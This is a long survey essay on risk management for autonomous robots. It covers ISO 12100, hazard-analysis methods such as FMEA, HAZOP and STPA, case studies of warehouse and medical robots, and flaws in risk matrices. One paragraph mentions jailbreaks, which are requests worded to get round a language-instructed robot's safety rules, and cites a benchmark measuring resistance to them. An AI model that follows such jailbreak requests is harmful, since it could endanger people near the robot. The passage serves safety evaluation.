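# Risk management for autonomous robots: methods for constraining them and evidence that harm falls

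## Robots, harm and the risk management process

Risk management for robots means finding out how a machine could hurt people, judging how likely and how serious the harm is, and reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Engineers developed the method on presses, saws and other machines that repeat one movement in one place. It is harder to apply to autonomous robots, a term that covers industrial arms, warehouse robots, humanoids and driverless cars. These robots sense, decide and move without a person directing each action, often on floors or roads that people are also using, and more and more of their software comes from training on data instead of rules that an engineer wrote.

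ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the general procedure for managing risk from machinery. The edition in force is *Safety of machinery* (2010), and its replacement is late. Two drafts were voted down and a third came out for comment in August 2026, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by IBF Solutions, which makes risk-assessment software. The second draft, ISO (2025), keeps the 2010 method and adds passages on artificial intelligence (AI) and cyberattacks. The French labour ministry objected to that draft over guards on transmission parts and the idea of tolerable risk, but did not object to the AI passages.

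### The basic terms, on one robot

In a hypothetical warehouse, a flat, wheeled robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a station where workers pick goods from it. The loaded unit weighs several hundred kilograms, and the route crosses an aisle that workers also use.

Harm here means injury or death of a person, or damage to property. ISO's definition covers only physical injury and damage to health. The wider definition is more useful for comparing robots, because crash records for driverless cars include many cases of minor vehicle damage.

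A hazard is a state or property of the system that can lead to harm. The shelf carrier's obvious hazard is the heavy load it moves close to people. Some hazards, such as this one, are present whenever the machine works. Others appear suddenly. One of ISO's examples, which also applies to the shelf carrier, is a fall caused by acceleration or braking. A moving load is still a hazard when the aisle is empty, but nobody is then in what ISO calls a hazardous situation.

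Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A bruised ankle every month and a crushed foot every ten years are both risks, and the definition does not specify how to weigh one against the other. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. ISO distinguishes the residual risk after the manufacturer's measures, such as a lower top speed, from the residual risk after the warehouse operator adds its own, such as a separate walkway and training. Workers are exposed to the second, which the manufacturer cannot fully control.

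A safety function keeps risk down, for example by stopping the robot when a person comes too near. ISO defines it as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. This definition covers the laser scanner that detects people's legs and also the brakes, even though the robot uses them all day for ordinary driving. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working correctly or failing in a safe way.

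The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the robot to work. For the shelf carrier, that might be a flat, dry, well-lit floor with trained adults on it, so a school party touring the building would fall outside it. The term comes from driverless cars. ISO 12100 has a similar concept, the "limits" of a machine, and its process begins by setting them.

### The process in ISO 12100

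The designer first writes down what the machine is for, who will be near it, how much space it needs and how long its parts last. This includes foreseeable misuse, which is unintended use that can be predicted from human behaviour, such as ducking under a raised shelf to avoid a detour. ISO lists the "path of least resistance" and pressure to keep machines running among the causes of such misuse. It also expects the designer to consider people who don't know the site rules, such as visitors and children. The 2025 draft adds limits on the use of AI, such as the type of data used to train it.

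Next comes the search for hazards, across the machine's whole life from transport to scrapping. ISO's list of tasks to examine includes clearing jams, cleaning and fault-finding as well as normal running, and this matters for the shelf carrier, because a technician lying on the floor to free a wheel is much closer to the machine than any picker. The designer has to consider the machine when it works as intended and also when it malfunctions. (The methods for doing this systematically are a subject of their own.)

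The designer then estimates the risk of each hazardous situation from the severity of the harm and its probability. ISO says the probability depends on how much people are exposed, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether a person could still avoid or limit the harm. A worker who crosses the aisle fifty times a shift has high exposure. The hazardous event is rare if the scanner rarely misses a leg, and the worker can probably step aside if the robot moves slowly. Useful data are often missing, in which case the estimate is qualitative. ISO also warns that a clean accident record does not prove that the risk is low, which is especially relevant to new robots.

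Risk assessment does not need great precision. The Bureau of Indian Standards says in its guidance that the benefit comes from the discipline of the process rather than from exact results, and ISO likewise tells designers to spend their effort on reducing risk.

In evaluation, the designer decides whether the risk needs further reduction. If it does, the designer applies a measure and repeats the assessment, checking whether the measure has created a new hazard. Suppose the designer gives the shelf carrier an emergency stop that triggers when a person steps into its path. Hard braking can tip a tall, loaded shelf, possibly onto that person. The designer then has to lower the shelf's centre of gravity, cap the speed or soften the braking, and estimate the risk again.

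### Why design comes before warnings

ISO prescribes an order for the measures. Designers must first try to remove or reduce the hazard through design. They then add safeguards, such as fences, light curtains and scanners, for what they cannot practicably deal with that way. They turn to information, such as warnings and instructions, and to training and protective equipment only for the risk that remains.

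For the shelf carrier, design measures include a layout that keeps robots and people in separate aisles and a lower top speed. The kinetic energy of a moving load is ½mv², so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. The scanner is a safeguard, and the sign reading "robots crossing" is information.

The order reflects how well each kind of measure holds up over time. Protection built into the machine's design is likely to stay effective. According to ISO, experience has shown that even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and that people may not follow instructions. People are more tempted to defeat a safeguard when it slows production. If drifting packing tape makes the scanner halt the robot forty times an hour, someone with a quota to meet will eventually cover the scanner. Design is also the only stage at which a hazard can be eliminated.

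The word "practicable" is a weakness here. A slower robot moves fewer shelves, and a manufacturer can always argue that the safest design would leave the machine useless. ISO ranks safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then usability, then cost. How closely manufacturers follow this ranking under commercial pressure is an empirical question. The Bureau of Indian Standards points out that adding safety measures after the design is final can raise costs and make the machine harder to use.

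### Which standard covers which robot

ISO 12100 applies to all machinery, but standards for particular machines take precedence where they differ from it. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, which ELE Times describes as typically fixed, and ISO/TS 15066 covers industrial robots that work alongside people. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. The American standard ANSI/A3 R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including the shelf carrier. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of road vehicles. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, groups UL 4600 and ISO 21448 under robots with AI in control, though both came from work on driverless cars.

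### Safety, security and reliability

Safety in this sense concerns accidents and security concerns attacks, though the resulting injury may be the same. In the 2025 draft, ISO holds that a cybersecurity breach creates no new hazards but can set off hazardous events. That seems right for the shelf carrier, because the hazard is the heavy moving load whether a software bug or an intruder has raised the speed limit. ISO generally leaves illegal misuse out of the risk assessment but makes an exception for cyber threats that could affect safety.

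Estimating likelihood is different for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. Robots that take instructions in ordinary language are open to "jailbreaks", requests worded to get round the safety rules. Google DeepMind has published a set of such requests as a test, and its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). A failure rate of one in 200 might be tolerable in some jobs if the failures are accidental misunderstandings of unusual requests, but it is less reassuring when an attacker can make 200 attempts.

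A reliable robot can still injure someone. ISO defines reliability as the ability to perform a required function, under stated conditions and for a given time, without failing. Suppose the shelf carrier waits ninety seconds at a junction while other robots clear it. A worker thinks it is parked and bends down in front of it to pick up a box. When the junction clears, the robot pulls away as programmed and runs the worker over. No part has failed and the robot has met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. ISO addresses this case in a note. A start-up within the normal automatic cycle is not classed as unintended, but the operator may not expect it, and the remedy is safeguarding.

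A robot can also be unreliable but fairly safe, as when it halts at every shadow. It becomes less safe once workers start entering its work area several times an hour to restart it.

### What learned components change

Learned models now control robots outside the laboratory. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. A humanoid using this model and a second one that tracked the overall workflow picked metal brackets out of bins on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany, with 96% success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google had not disclosed the number or duration of the trials. The success rate counts brackets placed in the right container and does not measure harm.

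Robots no longer need a model that specialists built for them. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. Performance varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, but none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

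Such systems strain three of the traditional process's assumptions. One is that the designer has fully specified the machine's behaviour at design time. On its page for the preceding model, *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind advertises that the robot can do tasks it wasn't trained to do. In the Artificial Analysis test, the code that moved the robot did not exist until the model had practised. A designer can still state where such a robot may go and how fast, but can't follow ISO's process of listing the tasks and examining each for hazards.

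Another assumption is that one can list the faults. ISO's catalogue of reasons for malfunction includes part failures, power disturbances and software errors, and the 2025 draft adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence", a single entry for a very open-ended class. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. Even if no component is broken, the robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may be wrong for that cup, or the movement may have come too late. An engineer who finds a design error in ordinary software can usually point to the faulty line and correct it, but a trained network has no such line. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) concludes that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the distinctive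 features of machine-learned software.

The remaining assumption is that validation, the check that the finished machine is safe for its use, happens once. Traditional practice already allows for some change, since ISO requires designers to update their information when they modify a machine, but robots that learn can change more often and less visibly. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) calls for a new safety check after any retraining or fine-tuning, along with separate safety logic that learning cannot bypass. These measures may still miss some changes because, as Gao and colleagues observe, a robot can store new records or skills in memory without any change to the model's parameters. A shelf carrier whose software has not changed since last month may therefore behave differently now.

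*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes robotics as a field that rarely assumes a learned controller will always behave correctly, and that gets its stronger guarantees by separating capability from safety. The preference for design measures fits this approach well, because a weak motor cannot push hard, whatever the software commands. But physical limits only prevent excessive force or movement. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes "action safety", the traditional concern with keeping movement within bounds, from "decision safety", which is about whether an action suits the situation. A shelf-carrying robot that gently sets its load down in front of a fire exit makes an unsafe decision without exceeding any speed or force limit.

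## Identifying hazards

The method used to identify hazards affects which ones are found. For example, a robot with no broken parts can still create a hazard by setting its load down in front of a fire exit. An engineer who searches for hazards by going through the parts list will probably miss this one, while an engineer who asks when the command "put down the load" would be dangerous has a fair chance of finding it. Four methods are in common use.

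### Four ways to search

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a machine's components, works out how each could fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the whole machine. For the shelf-carrying warehouse robot, one row of the table might list a dirty lens on the laser scanner as the failure, and the robot missing a person's legs as the effect. The analyst then scores the row for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting the failure, and combines the scores into a "risk priority number" (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*). FMEA takes failures one at a time and only covers hazards that start with a failure. It would leave out the robot pulling away from a junction just as a worker bends down in front of it, even though every component is working.

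Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction from FMEA. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For example, a robot hits a picker if the picker is in its path and the robot fails to stop, and it fails to stop if the scanner misses the picker or the brakes fail. The tree gives the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the accident, here "picker in path, scanner misses" and "picker in path, brakes fail". The method covers combinations that FMEA leaves out, but the analyst must already know which unwanted event to start from.

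A fault tree can also understate risk if it treats related failures as independent. Suppose a scanner and a camera each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. But if both feed networks that learned from the same pictures and fail on the same people, the rate is close to one in 1,000. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025), a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, drew a fault tree for a self-driving factory vehicle in which "insufficient or biased training data" appears in two places. He concluded that engineers cannot assume that layers of protection are independent when AI is involved.

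In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured brainstorm, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each intended function of a design. For the shelf carrier, this produces deviations such as more speed, less clearance and no stop signal. Chambers added guide words for learned components. "Misinterpretation" led to the hazard of a vehicle mistaking a reflective floor for open space, "overconfidence" to that of a vehicle attempting a gap it cannot clear, and "drift" to that of a vehicle driving worse as its surroundings change.

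HAZOP can identify hazards that arise when nothing has broken. But it covers only deviations from what the robot is supposed to do, and robots also encounter things unrelated to their task. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) examined published analyses of a robotic walking aid and a therapeutic robot for disabled children. Both analyses covered the robot's task but left out whatever else might be in the room.

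System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, human or machine, gives commands based on its model of the world, and accidents happen when a command is wrong for the situation. The analyst draws the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. "Move off" is dangerous when someone is bending down in front of the robot, so the analysis lists the accident at the junction even though nothing failed.

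STPA is laborious. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially, which makes the work hard for a team even when the system has five components. The method also doesn't rank scenarios, so analysts can end up with hundreds of them and no indication of which to deal with first.

### Amazon's analysis of a warehouse robot

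*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a full STPA of a robot much like the shelf carrier. Negri, the head of robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, presented it at an MIT workshop in March 2026. The robot moves goods at up to 2 metres per second, day and night, on a floor where pickers and maintenance staff also walk. A laser scanner sweeps the surroundings 30 times a second, a depth camera covers the area ahead, and a learned model combines their data into a "world state", the robot's picture of what is where.

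Negri begins with three losses: a worker's injury or death, damage to the building or equipment, and downtime. Three hazards can lead to them: the robot touching a worker or coming very close, moving fast near people, and entering a restricted zone or being unable to move.

Each hazard then becomes a constraint. The robot must stay more than its braking distance away from any person. It must drive no faster than 1.0 m/s within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 metre. It must keep out of restricted zones and always be able to move in normal operation. Downtime is not harm in the sense used so far, but the analysis should include it because otherwise a robot that never moved would meet every constraint.

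The next step is to diagram who commands what. A human operator sets the missions and can trigger an emergency stop. The navigation software consists of the learned perception model, a path planner, a motion controller and a simple safety check that either lets the robot continue or stops it immediately. The diagram already shows a gap, because the operator receives only periodic logs and so nobody finds out in real time that the perception model is performing badly.

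Going through the commands one by one, Negri arrives at nine unsafe control actions:

| Command | What is wrong with it | Context that makes it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Missing | Person within braking distance; the world state has a gap, or the input is out-of-distribution |
| Stop | Too late | Person within braking distance; the perception model takes 150 milliseconds |
| Stop | Lasts too long | Nobody there; the model has misclassified an object |
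| Resume moving | Too soon | Person still 0.8 m away; the model has regained confidence |
| Slow down | Missing | Person within 2 m; the software has no rule linking speed to distance |
| Slow down | Too weak | Person within 2 m; the robot slows to 1.5 m/s instead of 1.0 |
| Change route | Missing | Path leads into a restricted zone; the map is out of date |
| Update world state | Too late | The robot's estimate of its own position is more than 0.2 m off |
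| Update world state | Wrong | Out-of-distribution input; the model is confident and mistaken |

The last two are pieces of information more than commands, and Negri considers them very hard to capture with traditional FMEA.

He then asks how each unsafe action could happen and selects nine causal scenarios. Some involve deteriorating equipment or a lost signal, such as when the laser scanner's signal weakens without setting off an alarm, a motion sensor drifts over four hours, or radio interference blocks an emergency stop. A moved stack of pallets can also make the robot misjudge its position.

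Other scenarios can occur without a fault. In one, a passing robot blocks the scanner's view for two sweeps (67 milliseconds), during which a robot at full speed travels 13 centimetres. In another, the colour of the lighting shifts over three months and the model's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7%, with no monitoring to detect the drop.

### Yellow vests and a crowded floor

In one of Negri's scenarios, the yellow vests that workers wear to be seen keep a robot from detecting them, because the perception model's training data do not match what the workers are wearing. The robot doesn't stop, even though the camera and scanner work and the network runs as it was trained to.

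FMEA is somewhat more useful here than Negri suggests. Chambers' FMEA of the factory vehicle has a row for a vision system that misreads its surroundings, with unusual lighting or poses as the cause and an undetected person as a possible effect. An analyst who counts a wrong output as a failure can therefore start from the parts list and find the same hazard that STPA finds. With either method, someone still has to think of the specific cases. STPA leads to the row "the model is confident and mistaken", but the analyst has to come up with yellow vests, or a worker hidden behind a large box. Dogramadzi and colleagues describe this as a general limit of the usual methods, which can identify the logical types of hazard but leave engineers to find specific instances from their own knowledge and intuition. This is a serious weakness for learned components, because whatever confuses a network may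 look ordinary to a person.

In the other scenario, a system designed for 20 robots has to run 50, and its response time rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 m/s then travels about 36 centimetres before its brakes begin to act, instead of about 4, even though no individual robot has failed. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) calls such cases "emergent harm" and gives the example of warehouse robots that each behave correctly but together end up in deadlock. An FMEA of a single robot would probably miss this hazard because it covers only that robot's parts, not the number of other robots on the floor.

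The scenario leaves two points unresolved. Elsewhere in the analysis, Negri limits a zone to 40 robots, so a warehouse could run twice as many robots as the system was designed for and still be within its operational design domain. He also specifies that each robot does its safety computing on board, but doesn't explain why a larger fleet would slow that computing down. Perhaps each robot has more moving objects to track. In a neighbouring scenario, 15 people and 8 other robots raise the total delay to 116 milliseconds while every component stays within its specification.

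### What the eight requirements permit

From the scenarios Negri derives eight safety requirements:

1. The robot issues a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside its braking distance in 95% of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all of them.
2. The perception model detects at least 98% of hazards over 50,000 scenarios from the operational design domain.
3. When inputs are out-of-distribution, accuracy drifts or a sensor degrades, the robot slows to 0.5 m/s or less within 2 seconds.
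4. If one type of sensor fails, the robot still detects people in at least 99% of test scenarios.
5. At least 95% of safety interventions work, and fewer than 2% create a new hazard.
6. The robot acknowledges each safety command within 10 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the sender repeats the command up to three times, and every command arrives within 50 milliseconds.
7. The robot's estimate of its position is less than 0.2 metres off 99% of the time.
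8. The operator sees safety indicators in real time, and a decline of more than 5% leads to an investigation within 24 hours.

A requirement to detect 98% of hazards over 50,000 scenarios is testable, but it permits 1,000 misses. If the misses are momentary and scattered, the scanner may detect the person on its next sweep. If all 1,000 are people in yellow vests, the robot passes despite failing to detect a whole group of workers. Running more scenarios of the same kind would not help much, because 50,000 are already enough to estimate the detection rate for that collection to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The score also doesn't reflect hazards missing from the collection. Setting a separate minimum for each kind of clothing, posture and lighting would at least stop a robot from passing when it fails to detect one known group.

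Some of the other figures also look odd. A robot may take 2 seconds to slow down after noticing that it can't trust its model, and at full speed it could travel almost 4 metres in that time. Read literally, the second and fourth requirements set a higher standard for detection with a failed sensor than with all sensors working. If detection declined in the same way as accuracy does in the lighting scenario, a 5% trigger would bring in an investigator only once the share of misses had nearly quadrupled, from 1.8% to almost 7%.

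All of these are targets, and there are no field results. Negri presented the framework as a proposal while the analysis and simulation were still in progress. Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot on ten robots, to be followed by a six-month trial on 120. Negri's conclusion that the new design, which adds a runtime supervisor, satisfies all eight requirements refers to the design on paper.

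An attacker could deliberately cause several of the same scenarios, so analysts can list attack as another cause of an unsafe command. Chambers does this in his FMEA, where an attack on the sensor input is one of four failure modes. He gives it the highest severity of the four, 10, but it gets the lowest priority number, 160, because he rates its likelihood at only 2. The vision system that misreads its surroundings without an attack gets 315. The likelihood rating for an attack is hard to defend for long because it depends on people's intentions, which can change quickly.

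### A robot that has to hold a patient

Some robots have to touch people to do their job, unlike warehouse robots, which should keep away from them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, by Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues at the University of York (2026), analyses a two-armed prototype that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't hold the patients themselves because of the radiation.

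The team first mapped the procedure in eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient, with the help of radiographers, roboticists and representatives of a spinal injury charity. It then went through the steps with SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer-based systems. SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value, where "value" covers wrong data or too much force. At the X-ray step, "early" could mean an exposure before the patient is still. The team used STPA only for what the radiographer and patient might do wrong, such as the radiographer accepting a posture before it has settled or the patient moving before the arms have returned to rest.

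Many of the hazards occurred while all the components were working, and came from actions at the wrong moment and from people misreading the robot's state. Human errors clustered around two steps, finding the patient's posture and positioning the arms. Radiographers' errors tended to involve timing, attention or too much trust in the automation, while patients' had more to do with movement, discomfort or difficulty communicating.

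The team tightened all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. The robot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. Now that second starts only after the robot confirms that the posture is valid and the patient is ready. The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time. These changes make safety depend less on people acting at the right moment, which seems better than telling radiographers to be careful.

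One new requirement, that the arms go into a low-force, low-rigidity posture after a fault, may need another round of analysis. The posture is sensible if the danger is squeezing the patient, but a patient who relies on the arms to stay upright could slump. Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a model of the procedure and from expert judgement. They describe the requirements as inputs to later testing and do not claim to have shown that the robot is safe.

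They also argue that the combination revealed hazards that either method alone would probably have missed. That is plausible, but the study's design almost guaranteed this result, because SHARD covered the procedure and the machine while STPA covered only the people. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* describes an earlier project that divided the work in much the same way. Neither project shows which method an engineer should choose when there is time for only one.

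### Robots that take spoken orders

Amazon's robot carries goods and the York robot supports patients, so the analysts knew which job to analyse. A household robot that takes orders in ordinary language has no fixed list of jobs. Orders that use the same functions can also carry different risks, as with "bring me the soup" and "bring me the soup while the baby is crawling about".

Constraints on movement carry over fairly well, since a robot can keep further from people than its braking distance whatever it is carrying. But the load can still cause harm when the robot stops in time. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot delivering hot soup while a child is playing. When the child darts in front of it, the robot correctly makes an emergency stop, but the soup keeps moving and scalds the child.

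ARGOS is software that is meant to find such hazards automatically. It picks out the main elements of an order, such as "child" and "delivery", and looks up their physical properties in a rule base written by experts. For example, a child is unpredictable and changes direction quickly, and a delivery has to stay steady. A language model then works out how up to three of these factors could combine to hurt someone. In a second stage, the model receives the robot's physical limits and relevant passages from safety standards such as ISO 13482, and writes a requirement. In the soup example, the robot must limit its deceleration instead of stopping instantly.

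Braking gently enough to keep soup from spilling lengthens the robot's stopping distance. That distance is v²/2a, so a robot moving at 1 m/s stops in 25 centimetres if it brakes at 2 m/s² but needs a metre at 0.5 m/s². To avoid both a scald and a collision, the robot has to drive more slowly whenever it carries soup near a child.

In another example, involving a rose and a balloon, a model without the extra information treated the rose as an ordinary obstacle and limited the robot's speed. ARGOS looked up the thorns, inferred that they could burst the balloon at any speed, and limited the force of the robot's hand. This is an improvement, but keeping the rose and the balloon apart would be safer.

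Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios and had another AI model score the results from 1 to 10. Three human reviewers also scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. For uncovering rare hazards, the AI judge gave ARGOS 8.56 and the same language model on its own 6.24. The reviewers gave them 7.26 and 6.43, which reduced ARGOS's advantage from 2.3 points to 0.8, and individual scores varied by more than 2 points. The AI judge generally scored about 1.5 points too high. It also rated a version that reasoned step by step more favourably than the reviewers did, who called that version's output "correct nonsense". In one case, that version mentioned the risk of slipping six times.

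Only the AI judge scored the finished requirements. It gave the full system 7.97 overall and the unaided model 7.38. The physical properties accounted for most of the gain. When the model was given the standards without these properties, it scored 7.28, slightly lower than when unaided.

These scores measure how good a hazard looks to a reader. Chen and colleagues did not test the requirements on a robot or check the scenarios against real accidents. A property missing from the rule base could easily be missing from the results too. They present ARGOS as an assistant for experts, which seems about right on this evidence.

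### Does one method find more real hazards?

The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA identifies every cause that other techniques find, and more. If that were true, an engineer who had done an STPA could skip the other techniques.

In the most direct test, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. On average, STPA produced 44% of the software safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%, and the differences were statistically significant. STPA also took longer, at 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, so it produced only about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA.

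The experiment is small, with only three group reports per method, and most of the students had no earlier experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call their measure "recall", which would normally mean the share of all the real requirements that a method finds. Here it means each method's share of the requirements that the three methods produced between them, and the three averages add up to exactly 1. A method that splits one need into three separate requirements would therefore score better without making anything safer.

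Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car's forward collision-avoidance system and concluded that they deliver similar results. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA 22, but only 13 appeared on both lists. The eight hazards found only with FMEA count against the claim that STPA finds everything FMEA does, at least for STPA as people carry it out. A better analyst might have found all eight with STPA, and the study can't rule that out because it had one main analyst per method.

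When two methods identify different hazards, part of the difference may come from the people using them. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, had two groups of five analyse the same blood-thinner clinic on the same day, one with a healthcare version of FMEA and the other with a quicker what-if method. The FMEA group found 72 risks and the what-if group found 61. Counting partial matches as half, about 23 were common to both.

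The overlap between the two groups' lists allows a rough estimate of the total number of risks, using a method biologists use to count fish. One group found 61 risks, the other found 72, and 23 were on both lists, which gives a total of roughly 61 × 72 / 23, or about 190. Together the groups found about 110, so both missed some 80. The estimate assumes that the groups worked independently, but they shared facilitators and a diagram of the clinic's tasks. This probably made their lists more alike, so the real total may be higher. Both groups also largely missed poor communication between the clinic and other health services, which earlier investigations had identified as a serious problem but the diagram did not cover.

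A better test of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is to compare its predictions with the incidents that later occur. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared hospital teams' predictions for two antibiotics with 22 reported incidents, and the teams had foreseen 13 of them. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, an ordinary kind of error. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a radiotherapy centre's FMEA missed 13 of 38 incidents. Even a careful FMEA may therefore miss a third or more of later incidents, though these are single hospitals with few incidents, and reporting systems don't capture everything.

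There is no matching figure for STPA. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 published analyses, of which three-quarters used FMEA and a tenth used STPA. One analysis applied both methods to the same kind of treatment. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of them high-risk, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios and no ranking. Failure modes and causal scenarios are different units, so the totals don't show which method would have prevented more injuries.

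None of these comparisons involved a robot with learned components. A convincing comparison would have several teams per method list the hazards of the same robot, seal the lists, and count how many later incidents each team had foreseen. Until then, the case for using STPA on autonomous robots rests mainly on its logic, which is good because it can account for hazards that a parts list leaves out, such as the worker bending down at the junction. Potts and colleagues recommend using more than one method and combining the results with incident data. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a radiotherapy department where 15 months of staff reports revealed 16 failure modes that the original analysis had missed.

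## Estimating risk and deciding how much is acceptable

After listing the hazards, engineers have to estimate how large each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. The size of a risk is a question of fact, even when the data are poor. The decision also depends on who bears the risk, who benefits and how much it would cost to reduce it. Two engineers can agree that a fleet of robots will injure one worker every two years and still disagree about whether to run the fleet.

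### Rating the risks in a depot

In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) rated the risks of a depot where driverless delivery vans move between washing, charging and loading bays. Laser scanners and cameras around the depot monitor the floor, and a central computer sends each van a path ten times a second. The vans also carry their own radar and camera and can brake for obstacles.

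The team found eight hazards, all of which end with a van hitting a pedestrian. A van can lose its obstacle detection or its brakes, or accelerate when it shouldn't. Its radio link can drop out or become intermittent. The depot's sensors can stop detecting anything, its computer can mispredict where people and vehicles are heading, and the emergency stop can be unavailable.

The team rated these hazards using ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard. Severity runs from S1 to S3, where S3 means life-threatening or fatal injury. Exposure, or how often the dangerous situation arises, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C1 to C3, where C3 means that people can hardly avoid the harm. The sum of the three ranks determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. Anything lower is rated "QM", which means ordinary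 quality management is enough.

The vans were either slow (under 10 mph) or fast (10 to 25 mph), and the depot either restricted pedestrians' access or did not.

| Safety goal | Slow, restricted | Fast, restricted | Fast, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles itself | QM | QM | B |
| Brakes stop the van fully | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
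| Radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

Pandey and colleagues give only the final levels, but the pattern suggests how they arrived at them. Keeping pedestrians away from fast vans lowers all six levels by amounts consistent with a two-step fall in exposure. Also slowing the vans lowers the depot sensors and the emergency stop to QM, presumably because a slow van does less damage. The speed limit stays at A, probably because a van whose limiter has failed is no longer slow.

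The team recommends starting with slow vans in a restricted area. This follows from the table, but the table omits the option of running slow vans where pedestrians can walk freely, which a busy depot might well prefer.

Some of the inputs are doubtful. The team gives the van's own detection and brakes only a B, arguing that automatic emergency braking makes the situation partly controllable. But the hazards being rated are failures of that detection and those brakes, so emergency braking could not help. ISO 26262 also counts only what drivers and other road users can do to avoid a collision towards controllability, as Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, an account of how BMW assessed its first "eyes-off" driving system.

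No safety goal covers faulty prediction, the hazard most likely to come from a learned component. The van also stops only after three seconds without a radio signal. At 15 mph it travels 20 metres in that time, twice the range of its sensors, but the delay was justified by a figure of 10 metres.

### Can ratings put risks in the wrong order?

ISO 26262's table is a kind of risk matrix, which turns ranks for likelihood and severity into a priority. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example of how a matrix can get priorities wrong. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A matrix from a US military standard rates the first leak as medium risk and the second as high, even though the first loses more fuel.

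Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices perform worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5, and each hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.7 and severity 0.05 is high on one scale, so it rates as medium. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both, so it rates as low. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a risk of 0.035 for the first hazard and 0.14 for the second, so the hazard with the lower rating carries four times the risk. For hazards like these, choosing at random would give a company better decisions than using the matrix. Robot hazards may well fit this pattern, since bumps are common and crushing injuries are rare.

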